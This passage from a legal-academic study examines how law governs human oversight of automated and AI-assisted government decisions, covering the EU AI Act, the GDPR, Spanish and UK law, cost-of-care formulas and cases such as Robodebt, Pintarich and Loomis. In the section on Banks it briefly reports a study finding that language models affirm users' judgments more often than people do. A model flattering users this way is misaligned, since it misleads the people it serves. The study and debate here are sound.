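Article 14 also sets no clear limit on how much AI may support a decision. An official who signs 40 AI-drafted refusals has formally kept the power to decide. Article 15 is more precise about courts, reserving for the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting the ruling. A similar list for administrative decisions would specify which parts of the hardship request an official at the benefits office must decide herself.

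### Spain's position

Spain's national law defines automated decisions but sets no binding test for which powers an authority may automate. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 requires the authority to name in advance the bodies responsible for matters such as programming, supervision and appeals. In the central administration, a 2021 royal decree also requires the head of the competent body to authorise the automation by a resolution published online. An official can therefore approve automation that in Germany, outside tax and social law, would need its own legal provision.

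It is doubtful that Article 41 alone satisfies the GDPR. It recognises automated decisions in general but says little about safeguards for the people they affect. A court could find those safeguards elsewhere, for example in the rules on hearings and appeals or in the statute on a particular benefit. The office would have a stronger legal basis under a specific law that named both the decision and its safeguards.

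The non-binding Charter of Digital Rights of 2021 has the test that Article 41 lacks, but it makes a wide exception for automation provided for *normativamente*, with adequate safeguards. That Spanish term can cover government regulations as well as statutes, whereas Ponce Solé would let only parliament lift the reserve. The difference would matter mainly if a legislature copied the charter's wording.

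The regions have adopted different rules. Catalonia's objective-criteria rule also binds its municipalities, so a city office and a central state office in Barcelona can face different limits. Extremadura passed an urgent decree-law in March 2023, mainly to promote AI in the region. Galicia followed with Law 2/2025, which includes human oversight among its principles. Neither law can provide a general test for the rest of the country.

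The draft AI bill that the Spanish government presented in March 2025 dealt mainly with the authorities and penalties needed to enforce the EU's AI Act. A rule reserving discretionary powers for people would fit more naturally in Article 41 than in that bill.

### What the AI Act leaves open

The AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. It also bans using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but allows AI to support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. That exception works like a small human reserve, because a person must still make the assessment.

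The act contains no such rule for discretionary decisions in general. It classes AI systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, and so permits them subject to duties that include human oversight. The act would therefore not prohibit an AI system from deciding hardship waivers merely because the power is discretionary. The office would still need to satisfy Article 22 and national administrative law.

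The act comes closest to a general reserve in its discussion of courts. Under Recital 61, AI can support judges, but final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". The recital also excludes purely ancillary tasks, such as anonymising judgments, from the high-risk category. Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create binding duties by themselves. A ban on automated administrative decisions would also be difficult to derive from this recital because the passage concerns the administration of justice.

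| Rule | Test | Exceptions or conditions | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | No discretion or room for appraisal | Another legal provision must authorise automation | Vague terms that courts fully review may fall outside the ban |
| Germany, tax and social codes | No reason for an official to handle the case | An official takes over when a reason appears | The system may not recognise the reason |
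| Catalonia, Article 44.2 | Programming based on objective criteria and parameters | None in the article | A checklist can make a discretionary power look objective |
| Finland, 2023 rules | Nothing left that needs individual consideration | An official may assess those parts first | The authority must foresee what needs consideration |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent | "Draws strongly" is hard to prove, and a legislature can lift the ban |
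| Canada, federal directive | Level of impact | Levels I and II need no human decision | Departments score themselves, and safeguards can lower the level |
| France, 2018 ruling | Whether the algorithm can revise its own rules | The authority may validate changes, but must be able to explain the result | A frozen model avoids the ban on self-revision |
| Italy, Article 14 | Whether the system is AI | AI may support a person's decision | No limit on how closely the person follows the AI |
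| Spain, Article 41 | None based on the kind of power | The authority names the responsible bodies | Discretionary powers have no express protection |
| Spain, digital rights charter | Discretionary decision | Rules may allow automation with adequate safeguards | Not binding, and a regulation might be enough to lift it |
| EU AI Act | Listed prohibited uses | Some bans have exceptions of their own | No general reserve for discretion, and recital 61 concerns only courts |

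## What the law requires of the people who supervise

The AI Act allows a benefits office to use AI in assessing who is eligible for help, provided people can oversee the system effectively. Article 14 sets out what those people must be able to do. It applies to high-risk systems whether they decide alone or help an official decide.

Much government automation falls outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The act's definition of AI is not meant to cover purely hand-written rules, so Article 14 would probably not apply to a scheme like Robodebt. The duty to supervise such systems has to come from data protection law and general administrative law.

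### What a supervisor must be able to do

Oversight under Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A vendor can easily foresee that busy officials will approve drafts unread. Oversight is meant especially for risks that remain once the act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, are met. A vendor therefore cannot sell an inaccurate system and leave the buyer's staff to correct it.

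The act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a vendor could build a screen that links each statement in a draft to its source. It could also recommend that an official decide a sample of files each day without seeing the drafts, and the office using the system would have to provide that official. An office that develops its own system has both sets of duties.

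The provider must deliver the system in a form that gives supervisors five abilities. The examples in the table are illustrations, not legal requirements.

| Ability | What the provider might supply | What the office has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Error rates for each type of case, and alerts when refusals rise | Someone who knows the benefit well enough to recognise a wrong result |
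| Remain aware of automation bias | An option to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has decided | Enough time to disagree |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a fraud score of 70 means | Practice on real files |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An override that still works after the notice has gone out | Permission to use it without a penalty |
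| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop control and a list of unfinished cases | An official who may order the stop, and staff to finish the cases |

The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A reviewer who handles single files may not need a stop button, but the monitor can hardly work without one.

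The second ability is the weakest, because the supervisor only has to be able to stay aware of automation bias, and awareness may not change what she does. Ponce Solé mentions people who died in the desert after following their satellite navigation exactly, though most drivers know that such devices make mistakes. A warning about over-reliance would not have covered the effect in Green and Chen's loan experiment, where a score made people more cautious without their noticing.

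Compliance is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for judging whether overseers recognise automation bias or understand a system's limits well enough. An inspector can easily confirm that the office ran a training course, but to find out whether the course worked, she would need something like test cases with planted errors.

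The fourth ability is a stronger requirement, because the supervisor must be able to override the output "in any particular situation". Spain's VioGén system let police officers raise a woman's risk level but not lower it. This one-way override is hard to reconcile with the wording, unless a court accepts that it was proportionate given the danger of wrongly lowering a level.

### Two people for a face match

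Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, typically from a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover a check that only confirms that an applicant is who she claims to be.

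The word "separately" is important. Suppose, with invented figures, that each checker wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent. If the second checker sees the first one's signature and always agrees, the figure stays at 20 per cent. Even checkers who work apart will probably do worse than 4 per cent, because a close lookalike can fool both of them. A second check also means that more true matches are rejected. If each checker independently rejects 10 per cent of true matches, the pair will confirm only 81 per cent of them.

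EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Authorities are most likely to use the technology in these fields, where a false match can lead to arrest or detention. The rest of Article 14 still applies. A legislature that wants to use the waiver should have to show why a second person could not check the match before officers detain someone.

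### What the office owes its supervisors

Most of Article 14 concerns the design of the system. The duty to provide suitable people comes from Article 26. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. The list does not include time, but an office that gives one official 500 drafts a day is hardly supporting that official. No court has yet had to decide whether an impossible workload breaches this duty, because Article 26 does not yet apply.

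Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That is short for a benefits office. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and an office that kept logs for only six months would have no record of which data and software version had produced most of the faulty decisions.

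As adopted in 2024, Article 4 required providers and deployers to do what they could to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. In November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. VDE, a German engineering association, interprets the "competence" that Article 26 requires in light of Article 4. But Article 26 separately requires training for supervisors, so weakening Article 4 would not release the office from that duty.

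Article 27 requires a public body to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system. According to Taylor Wessing, a law firm, the assessment must cover how and how often the body will use the system, whom it will affect, the specific risks, the human oversight measures and what the body will do if a risk materialises. The benefits office would be wise to include the number of files per official and the minutes allowed for each. Article 27 requires the body to describe the oversight but not to show that it catches errors.

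These duties will apply later than the EU first planned. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include benefits, policing and migration. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The postponement didn't change the wording of Article 14. The original act also gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use, unless the design of those systems changed significantly before then.

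One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for writing harmonised technical standards. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard, a provider that follows it can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has issued a guideline on human oversight based on the June 2024 text of the act. It may help Spanish authorities prepare, but a national guideline creates no presumption of compliance. Even a finished standard will suit screens, logs and stop buttons better than staffing, because it can't specify how many officials each buyer employs.

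### What counts as meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so an authority has an incentive to claim that a person took part. Under the EU data protection authorities' guidelines on the article, a "token gesture" does not count as human involvement. If an official routinely applies the system's results without influencing them, the decision is still based solely on automated processing. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

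The last condition is the most demanding. A senior official with full power to reverse a refusal would fail it if her screen showed only the draft and an "approve" button. A reviewer who had the woman's whole file but only a minute to read it would also fail.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, but ministers may make regulations on which kinds of involvement count. They could rule out one-click approvals, or declare a weak form of review sufficient.

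Less depends on the answer in the UK than in the EU, because the UK act generally allows fully automated decisions with significant effects if they don't involve sensitive data and the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on health data remain under tighter limits, which would apply to a decision based on the hospital letter in the woman's file.

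The UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI, which it first wrote under the older law, helps to fill the gap. Under it, reviewers should actively check recommendations and not apply them routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh factors that the system left out. An office could use its own records to show that its reviewers do this, for example by comparing decisions made with and without the system's output. The Dane County and Catalan records show why a low override rate would not prove that the reviewers' involvement was token.

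Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in September 2026, concluding that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). The committee wants the reviewer to have enough information and independence to reach her own objective view. It also wants stronger safeguards for automated decisions in UK data protection law, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026).

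A requirement of independence adds to the European test, because an official might have authority, competence and the whole file but still fall short if she read the system's recommendation first and then looked for reasons to agree. Strictly applied, the committee's standard would require her to form a view before seeing the recommendation, which would protect her judgment but save the office little time.

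Crick, who advises a UK government department on science but was writing in a personal capacity, adds that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on her judgment in the time available. He says the applicant's agency matters too. The applicant may need to know that AI influenced the decision, understand enough to challenge it and have somewhere effective to take the challenge, none of which the reviewer's independence provides.

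The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises the way developers pass liability to the bodies that use their systems, because those bodies are often less able to find the risks. The report's 20 recommendations include approval of high-risk systems before use and due diligence duties along the whole supply chain (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). The government's reply made no commitment to a dedicated AI bill or a statutory oversight body, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, so the committee's test of independence remains advice.

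### How much care is enough

None of these rules specifies how much an authority must spend on supervision. Article 14 requires measures commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context, which gives a manager little help in choosing between two reviewers and ten. Ponce Solé connects good administration with a legal duty of due care, and he proposes to quantify that duty by adapting a formula from the American judge Learned Hand.

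Hand set out the formula in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about an absent human supervisor. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank when the man employed to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that the owner's liability depended on whether the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm it would do. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

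In Ponce Solé's version, the cost of care, C, should be at least the probability of harm, p, multiplied by its gravity, D:

C ≥ p × D

Suppose that the benefits office's system has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly refusing an application, and that a wrongful refusal costs the applicant a year's allowance of 500 euros a month, or 6,000 euros. The office should spend at least 120 euros on care for each application. At 40 euros an hour, that pays for three hours of an official's time. For 500 applications a day, the office would need about 188 officials.

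The formula is useful because it makes an authority compare its savings with the harm it may do to other people. An office that spends 67 cents on a one-minute review when the expected harm is 120 euros should have to justify spending so little. But the formula sets too high a minimum for spending on review, because it assumes that review would prevent all the expected harm. If review prevents only 40 per cent of the harm, its benefit is 48 euros, and an office that spent 120 euros on it would waste 72.

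Review can also cause harm. With d for the share of errors that reviewers correct and f for the share of right decisions that they wrongly overturn, the benefit per case is

D × [pd − (1 − p)f]

if both kinds of mistake do equal damage. With f at 0.5 per cent, the benefit falls from 48 euros to about 19. Above roughly 0.8 per cent, the review does more harm than good, even if it costs the office nothing.

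Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would avoid, and an office can do the same for each additional period of review. Suppose that the first ten minutes prevent 30 per cent of the harm, a benefit of 36 euros, and cost less than 7 euros, leaving aside wrongful overturns. Another 20 minutes raise the share prevented to 40 per cent, but they add 12 euros of benefit and cost about 13, so the office should probably spend that money elsewhere.

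It might spend it on monitoring, since, as Ponce Solé himself notes, a programming error can affect far more people than one official's decision. In the earlier example of a fault that produced ten wrong decisions a day, checking 25 files a day would usually have revealed the fault about 350 wrong decisions sooner than appeals would. At 6,000 euros each, those decisions come to 2.1 million euros. If such a fault has a 5 per cent chance of occurring each year, the checks are worth about 105,000 euros a year and cost about 40,000, at ten minutes a file and 240 working days.

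These calculations depend on p, d and f, which most offices have never measured, and on a value for D that leaves out much of what matters. A refusal may cost the woman 6,000 euros in rent, but the humiliation of having a machine ignore her account of her mother's illness cannot be priced. Counting only financial loss would also give less protection to people who claim small sums, although 60 euros a month may matter more to a poor pensioner than a larger amount does to someone else. A right should not depend on the calculation either. If the law entitles the tenant with back pay to a hearing, the office owes her one even if hearings cost more than the errors they prevent. The formula is best used to decide how much further care to provide once the office has respected such rights.

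### When oversight becomes an excuse

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who ran the loan and bail experiments with Chen, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms reliably, when the evidence suggests they cannot. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by legitimising the systems. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

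Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) develop the second part of this criticism in *Humanwashing*. The title compares the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, where a company advertises its environmental virtues and omits the uncomfortable facts. They think the law rewards the practice, since data protection rules on automated decisions mostly apply only if no person is involved. The EU's withdrawn proposal on AI liability would also have excluded systems in which a human played a role.

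Wilson and colleagues also blame the metaphor "in the loop". It can mean having control, but people also use it to mean being kept informed, which normally requires no action. An office can therefore promise that a person has control when it only keeps them informed. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports the claim. If the person has no evident effect, they think the label is probably humanwashing.

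That is a sensible question to put to an authority, though the paper does not measure how common humanwashing is. A good review could also fail the paper's test because nobody had evaluated it. That risk is tolerable for a public authority because it controls the records and can run the evaluation.

Green's claim about ability is too broad if it means that oversight never works. Call workers in Allegheny County noticed risks that a faulty score had missed, and about a tenth of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did better than the algorithm. But these cases support his complaint about the policies, which seldom require anyone to check whether the people assigned to supervise are able to do it.

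He proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with their approval.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires the benefits office to describe the risks and its oversight before it starts using the system, and generally to notify the market surveillance authority. It does not require the office to test its reviewers or seek public approval. Requiring a test would be the more valuable addition, since an office could give its reviewers 200 planted cases in a pilot and publish the results.

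The effect of requiring democratic approval is harder to assess. Robodebt was a budget measure, and a government that wanted the savings might well have won a vote on it. But a duty to justify the method publicly could have revealed the internal legal advice of 2014 before the department sent its first letter. Approving every minor system would take up time that legislators need for the dangerous ones, so the requirement would have to depend on how much a mistake could harm people.

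### What the supervisor needs from other people

Gaube and colleagues share some of Green's worries and warn that poor oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and sets conditions that an authority can check.

Oversight has to be deliberate. Somebody must assign the role, train the person and give her a place in the organisation. An official who just happens to see drafts before they go out is not supervising them. To intervene, the supervisor needs to understand when action is necessary and have enough control to take it. Gaube and colleagues group the factors she depends on into human (knowledge, skill and motivation), technical (such as a usable screen and accurate information about uncertainty) and organisational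 (time, resources and clear responsibilities). Article 14 deals mostly with the technical factors, and Article 26 partly covers the human and organisational ones.

They also expect several people to share the work. The benefits office could combine a reviewer for hard cases with a monitor and a lawyer who reads every lost appeal. In Michigan and Australia, the lawyer would probably have been the most useful of the three, because the faults were in the rules, which staff were applying as instructed.

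The framework sets out conditions that should help make oversight effective, based on research in several fields. It acknowledges that researchers do not yet understand what makes oversight effective, so an authority that meets all the conditions still has to measure the results.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professional expertise depends on relationships, so an official's ability to oversee a system depends on how she works with colleagues, developers and the people her decisions affect. A reviewer who is unsure about the two missing weeks might once have asked a colleague, but she may not bother if the system gives her a confident answer.

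Banks expects AI to reduce such conversations and to make its users less tolerant of criticism. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did so. The study supports her concern about criticism, but it does not show that officials talk to one another less once they have an AI system. Her article is an opinion piece, and that part of it remains a prediction.

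Her point about developers is easier to act on. Officials know which documents applicants misunderstand, while developers know which inputs the model handles badly. Banks wants developers to study how professionals work together as well as consult individual experts, and she describes professionals working with technologists to curate data and monitor models. The benefits office's contract could require the vendor to attend a monthly review of overrides and successful appeals, and to report what it changed as a result. The office could also give its reviewers an hour a week to discuss the cases on which they disagreed. For ten reviewers at 40 euros an hour, that would cost 400 euros a week, or about 80 cents for each of the 2,000 hard cases the office handles in a four-week month.

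## Why answerability for supervision cannot pass to an algorithm

If the benefits office's monthly review reveals a fault, nobody acts on it, and 450 people wrongly lose their rent money, somebody has to answer for that. Answering for supervision means explaining what you did or failed to do, correcting what can still be corrected, and accepting the consequences, which may range from a court order to dismissal. An office that wants to save money on monitors as well as reviewers may want to let software supervise software. Whether it can depends on which part of supervision it hands over.

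### Detecting, intervening and answering

Detecting faults is the easiest part of supervision to hand over to a program. A program can count refusals, compare groups, rerun last month's cases after each update and check every date in a draft against the register, and its performance does not decline after half an hour. But it can only compare the system's output with a standard that somebody has given it. A program that checked Robodebt's sums against the scheme's rules would have found the averaging in order, as the Ombudsman did.

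Software can also make some decisions to intervene. The office could have it hold back refusal notices whenever the week's refusals pass 540, the alarm level that produces about one false alarm a year. A needless hold would do little harm, delaying about 100 refusals for each day it lasted, and no monitor would have to find a director to sign the order. A person has to judge that the fault has gone before the notices restart, so the program should be able to stop them but not release them. A threshold also cannot settle whether to give up a scheme such as Robodebt, which the government was counting on for savings.

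Software cannot take over answerability for supervision. A program can write an explanation and reopen a thousand files overnight, but it loses nothing when it is wrong. Retraining it or switching it off may prevent the error from recurring, but a person has to order that and must then explain why they did not do so sooner.

A legislature could try to get round this by making the system a legal person with a fund to pay for its mistakes. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, an idea the European Commission did not take up. Such a fund could repay the woman her rent, but members of parliament could not question the system about the refusals, and voters could not remove it from office. Compensation can come from a fund, an insurer or the treasury, whoever was at fault. A law that also let officials pass answerability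 to the system would release the officials from it without making the system answerable.

Investigators of Australia's Robodebt scheme could ask officials what they had known and whom they had told, but they could not question the scheme's averaging formula. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commissioner reported that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times in connection with the scheme. The process was slow, and the commissioner could not sanction officials who had already left.

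### From the statute to the court

In Spanish administrative law, answerability begins with the body that holds a power by statute. Under Article 8 of Law 40/2015, that body cannot renounce the power. It may delegate the exercise of the power to another body, but the law still treats the resulting decisions as those of the delegating body. A program is not a body, so no authority can legally delegate the exercise of a power to it. When a system awards the 60-euro supplement, the award is legally an act of the authority.

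Article 41.2 of the same law also requires an authority, before it automates anything, to name the body or bodies in charge of the system's specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, where appropriate, the audit of the system and its source code. It must also name the body that answers if someone challenges a decision. A pensioner refused by the system therefore knows which body to appeal against. The authority owes her reasons, and a court can compare them with the law and her file. If the refusal was unlawful and harmed her, the authority may have to compensate her, and it can recover the money from an official who acted with intent or serious negligence.

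Article 41.2 requires authorities to name bodies but does not require those bodies' staff to be competent. Authorities do not always meet even the article's modest requirements. Ponce Solé points to published decisions from state, regional and local authorities that omit details such as the system's specifications.

The second gap is that the article applies only where no public employee directly takes part. If an official signs all 500 of the day's drafts, the office does not have to name anyone to supervise the software that wrote them. In *El uso de sistemas basados en inteligencia artificial por las Administraciones públicas*, Berning Prieto (2023) borrows a category from the Italian jurist Carloni that fits this official, a person who takes part "at the service" of the machine and has no control over it. He still thinks the legal safeguards can be looser than for full automation, as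 long as the official gives proper reasons. This is hard to reconcile with his description, because someone who does not control a decision cannot give the real reasons for it.

The authority as a whole answers to the applicant in every case. Inside the authority, the person who answers should be the one who could have prevented the fault:

| What went wrong at the benefits office | Who could have prevented it | Who should answer for it |
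|---|---|---|
| The system used last year's income table | Whoever maintains the system | The head of that unit |
| A reviewer missed the letter about the woman's mother | The reviewer, if she had time to open the file | The reviewer, or the director who gave her a minute per file |
| Refusals doubled and nobody stopped the system | The official with power to stop it | That official |
| The system gave too little weight to hardship | Whoever approved its priorities | The director, or the politicians who set the policy |

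Authorities most easily overlook the last row, a mistake that Santoro calls the "oversight fallacy". He separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide how much fairness matters compared with efficiency. Residents take political errors to their elected representatives, who may find that someone settled the matter years earlier in a specification. This is a good reason to have politicians approve a system's priorities in writing, since otherwise they can truthfully say they never chose them.

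### Whether a decision needs a mind

Insisting that only a human mind can make a legal decision can make people less answerable, as an Australian case shows. In 2014 a taxpayer named Pintarich, who owed tax and a large interest charge, received a letter from the tax office. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. He borrowed the money and paid, but the tax office then told him that he still owed most of the interest. An official had entered some details into a system that generated letters in bulk, and the letter had gone out without his seeing the finished text.

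In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court held by two judges to one that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. The majority reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the letter expressed a conclusion that no official had reached. Duncan Kerr, dissenting, argued that the idea of a decision has to keep up with how authorities now work. He thought that letting an authority disown what it had plainly told someone would undermine basic principles of administrative law.

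Kerr had the better argument on answerability. Under the majority's test, the authority was not bound by its own letter, even though requiring a human decision-maker seems protective. Applied widely, the test could also leave people unsure how to challenge an automated refusal, since courts often review only "decisions". The case is limited because the majority regarded the facts as unusual and the system produced letters, not rulings on tax. Even so, the High Court declined to hear an appeal.

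Legislation can avoid the problem by attributing the output to an official. Australian social security law lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count as her own. Spain's definition of automated action has a similar effect. If the benefits office's system awarded 640 euros instead of 460, the office could correct a plain arithmetical slip. In most other cases it would have to follow a formal procedure to withdraw the award, and could not simply declare that nobody had decided it. The rule also holds when the error disadvantages the applicant. Berning Prieto reports Huergo Lora's view that an algorithm never replaces the legal rule it applies, so a decision produced by a badly configured algorithm is invalid.

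### A name on the file

Attribution identifies whom a court can summon, but it does not ensure that anyone cared about the outcome. In a 2023 article on discretion in the automated state, Sancho McCann argues that algorithms do not exercise discretion, and that what looks like machine discretion is a change in the relations between people, which takes choices away from the administrators whom the legislature expected to make them. An official who grants a hardship waiver commits to a position on the applicant's case, and may have to defend it to a colleague, a judge or herself. That human commitment is missing when a system produces the same result.

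One reply is that the commitment has only moved to the director who approved the system. She has taken a position on how it should treat hardship, and may have thought about it harder than an official with 40 requests to handle. This is enough for the 60-euro supplement, because only the rule needs defending. It is not enough for the waiver, because the director took a position only on the kinds of hardship she had thought of, and the woman's may not be among them. McCann's argument therefore supports a human reserve for discretion, and unlike the argument from empathy, it does not depend on whether a machine could understand the woman. But it assumes that officials commit themselves to their decisions, which is unlikely when they have a minute per file.

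An official can also be blamed for something they did not control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots had little practice in flying by hand at that height and had to cope with a confusing set of signals, but public discussion focused on their errors.

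Another case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she shared the fault. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to become complacent.

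The benefits office could create such a position without meaning to. If its system drafts ten wrong decisions a day and a reviewer with a minute per file catches four, the other six go out in her name. That makes 1,440 wrong decisions in a year of 240 working days, all of them formally hers. Following the system may protect her inside the office, as Martínez Cristóbal argues, until a newspaper reports one of the refusals and the office needs somebody to blame, but in neither case does anyone ask who set her workload.

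Experimental evidence on blame is mixed. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed the one that made it. When both had, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would. This fits Elish's concern in the cases that matter most for review, where the system errs and the reviewer misses the error. However, judgements about hypothetical crashes may not carry over to benefit refusals.

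Putting a reviewer's name on the file is therefore not enough to make her answerable. She can fairly answer for errors she had the time, information and power to correct, and the official who withheld any of these should answer for those she could not correct as a result. To assign responsibility this way, the office has to record how many files it gave each reviewer as well as what she signed.

### How a court can review the system behind a decision

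A judge who sees only the refusal cannot trace any of this. Ponce Solé therefore treats an automated decision as the result of two linked procedures. In the first, the authority specifies, checks and approves the system. In the second, it uses the system to decide a particular case. The first may happen years earlier, but a serious defect in it can invalidate the later decision. If an authority never named the bodies that Article 41.2 requires, he considers all the system's later decisions void. If it named a supervisor who could not do the job, he would normally treat the approval as open to annulment, and annulling the approval would also invalidate the individual decision.

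In the first procedure, he wants judges to ask whether the authority weighed the costs and benefits of automating, consulted the public and appointed a supervisor with enough technical knowledge. Spanish law does not expressly require authorities to weigh costs and benefits, so he derives that duty from the right to good administration.

In the second procedure, the judge should check the data, the hearing and the reasons. The authority would have to explain in ordinary language what influence the system had. If an official took the final decision, her reasons should state why she accepted or rejected the system's suggestion, and a formula such as "in agreement with the system" would not be enough. This requirement would expose the official who signs 40 drafted refusals, unless the system had also drafted her reasons for agreeing with it.

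A 2022 ruling by the Paris administrative court shows that judges can review the calculation behind a decision an official has signed. French schools use a points system called Affelnet to allocate places. One pupil was assigned his sixth choice, and his points had been calculated incorrectly. The court annulled the allocation because the error had influenced the committee that gave an opinion and, through it, the official who decided. The court could do this because the system used points that a judge could add up again.

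Time limits can prevent the woman from challenging the algorithm's approval together with the refusal. Spanish jurists disagree about whether an algorithm counts as a regulation. If it does, she can challenge its approval when she challenges the refusal, however old the approval is, although courts seldom annul a regulation on procedural grounds this way. If the approval is an ordinary administrative act, the deadline probably passed before she had heard of the system, and she would first have to ask the authority to reopen the approval. Ponce Solé proposes treating the approval and the individual decision as one procedure that ends only with the decision, so that she can challenge both together. Some solution of this kind is necessary, because almost nobody will sue over the approval of software before it has been used to refuse them something.

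Ponce Solé warns that judges could still fail. One risk is indifference. On an older view of discretion, the law does not govern which of several lawful outcomes an authority picks, and a judge who held that view would not examine a machine's choice. Another risk is insufficient review, because judges are also prone to automation bias and may rely too heavily on technical experts. Spanish courts used to give more weight to reports by public officials than to other expert evidence, a habit that the Supreme Court rejected in 2022. He proposes training for judges and suggests that a corps of court experts might be worth its cost in the most important cases.

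The third is deference, in which judges review a decision less strictly because the authority has more expertise or democratic legitimacy. He wants judges to take a "hard look" instead, the American term for close scrutiny of an agency's reasoning. He argues that Spanish legislation on automation is thin and that one faulty system can harm thousands of people. He concedes that authorities often know more than courts and that judges must not take over decisions that belong to the executive.

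Ponce Solé also cites Coglianese, but the passage he quotes offers weak support. It says that agencies should not always receive deference, as a qualification to Coglianese's argument that American courts usually will defer. Coglianese notes that the US Supreme Court told judges in *Baltimore Gas* (1983) to be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. He expects basic information and test results to satisfy the courts.

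The two positions are closer in practice than they seem. A judge who cannot follow a neural network can still ask who tested it, on which cases, how many errors they found and what they did about them. Examining the answers closely requires little technical knowledge and leaves the decision with the authority. Authorities may learn to produce the right documents, so the judge needs to see the test results as well as the certificate.

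### Loomis, the Italian teachers and BOSCO

*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how little a court may require when a person has signed the decision. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge looked at his high score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from criminal records and a 137-item questionnaire, and mentioned it. Loomis could not find out how the tool's developer weighted the answers because the company regarded the weighting as a trade secret.

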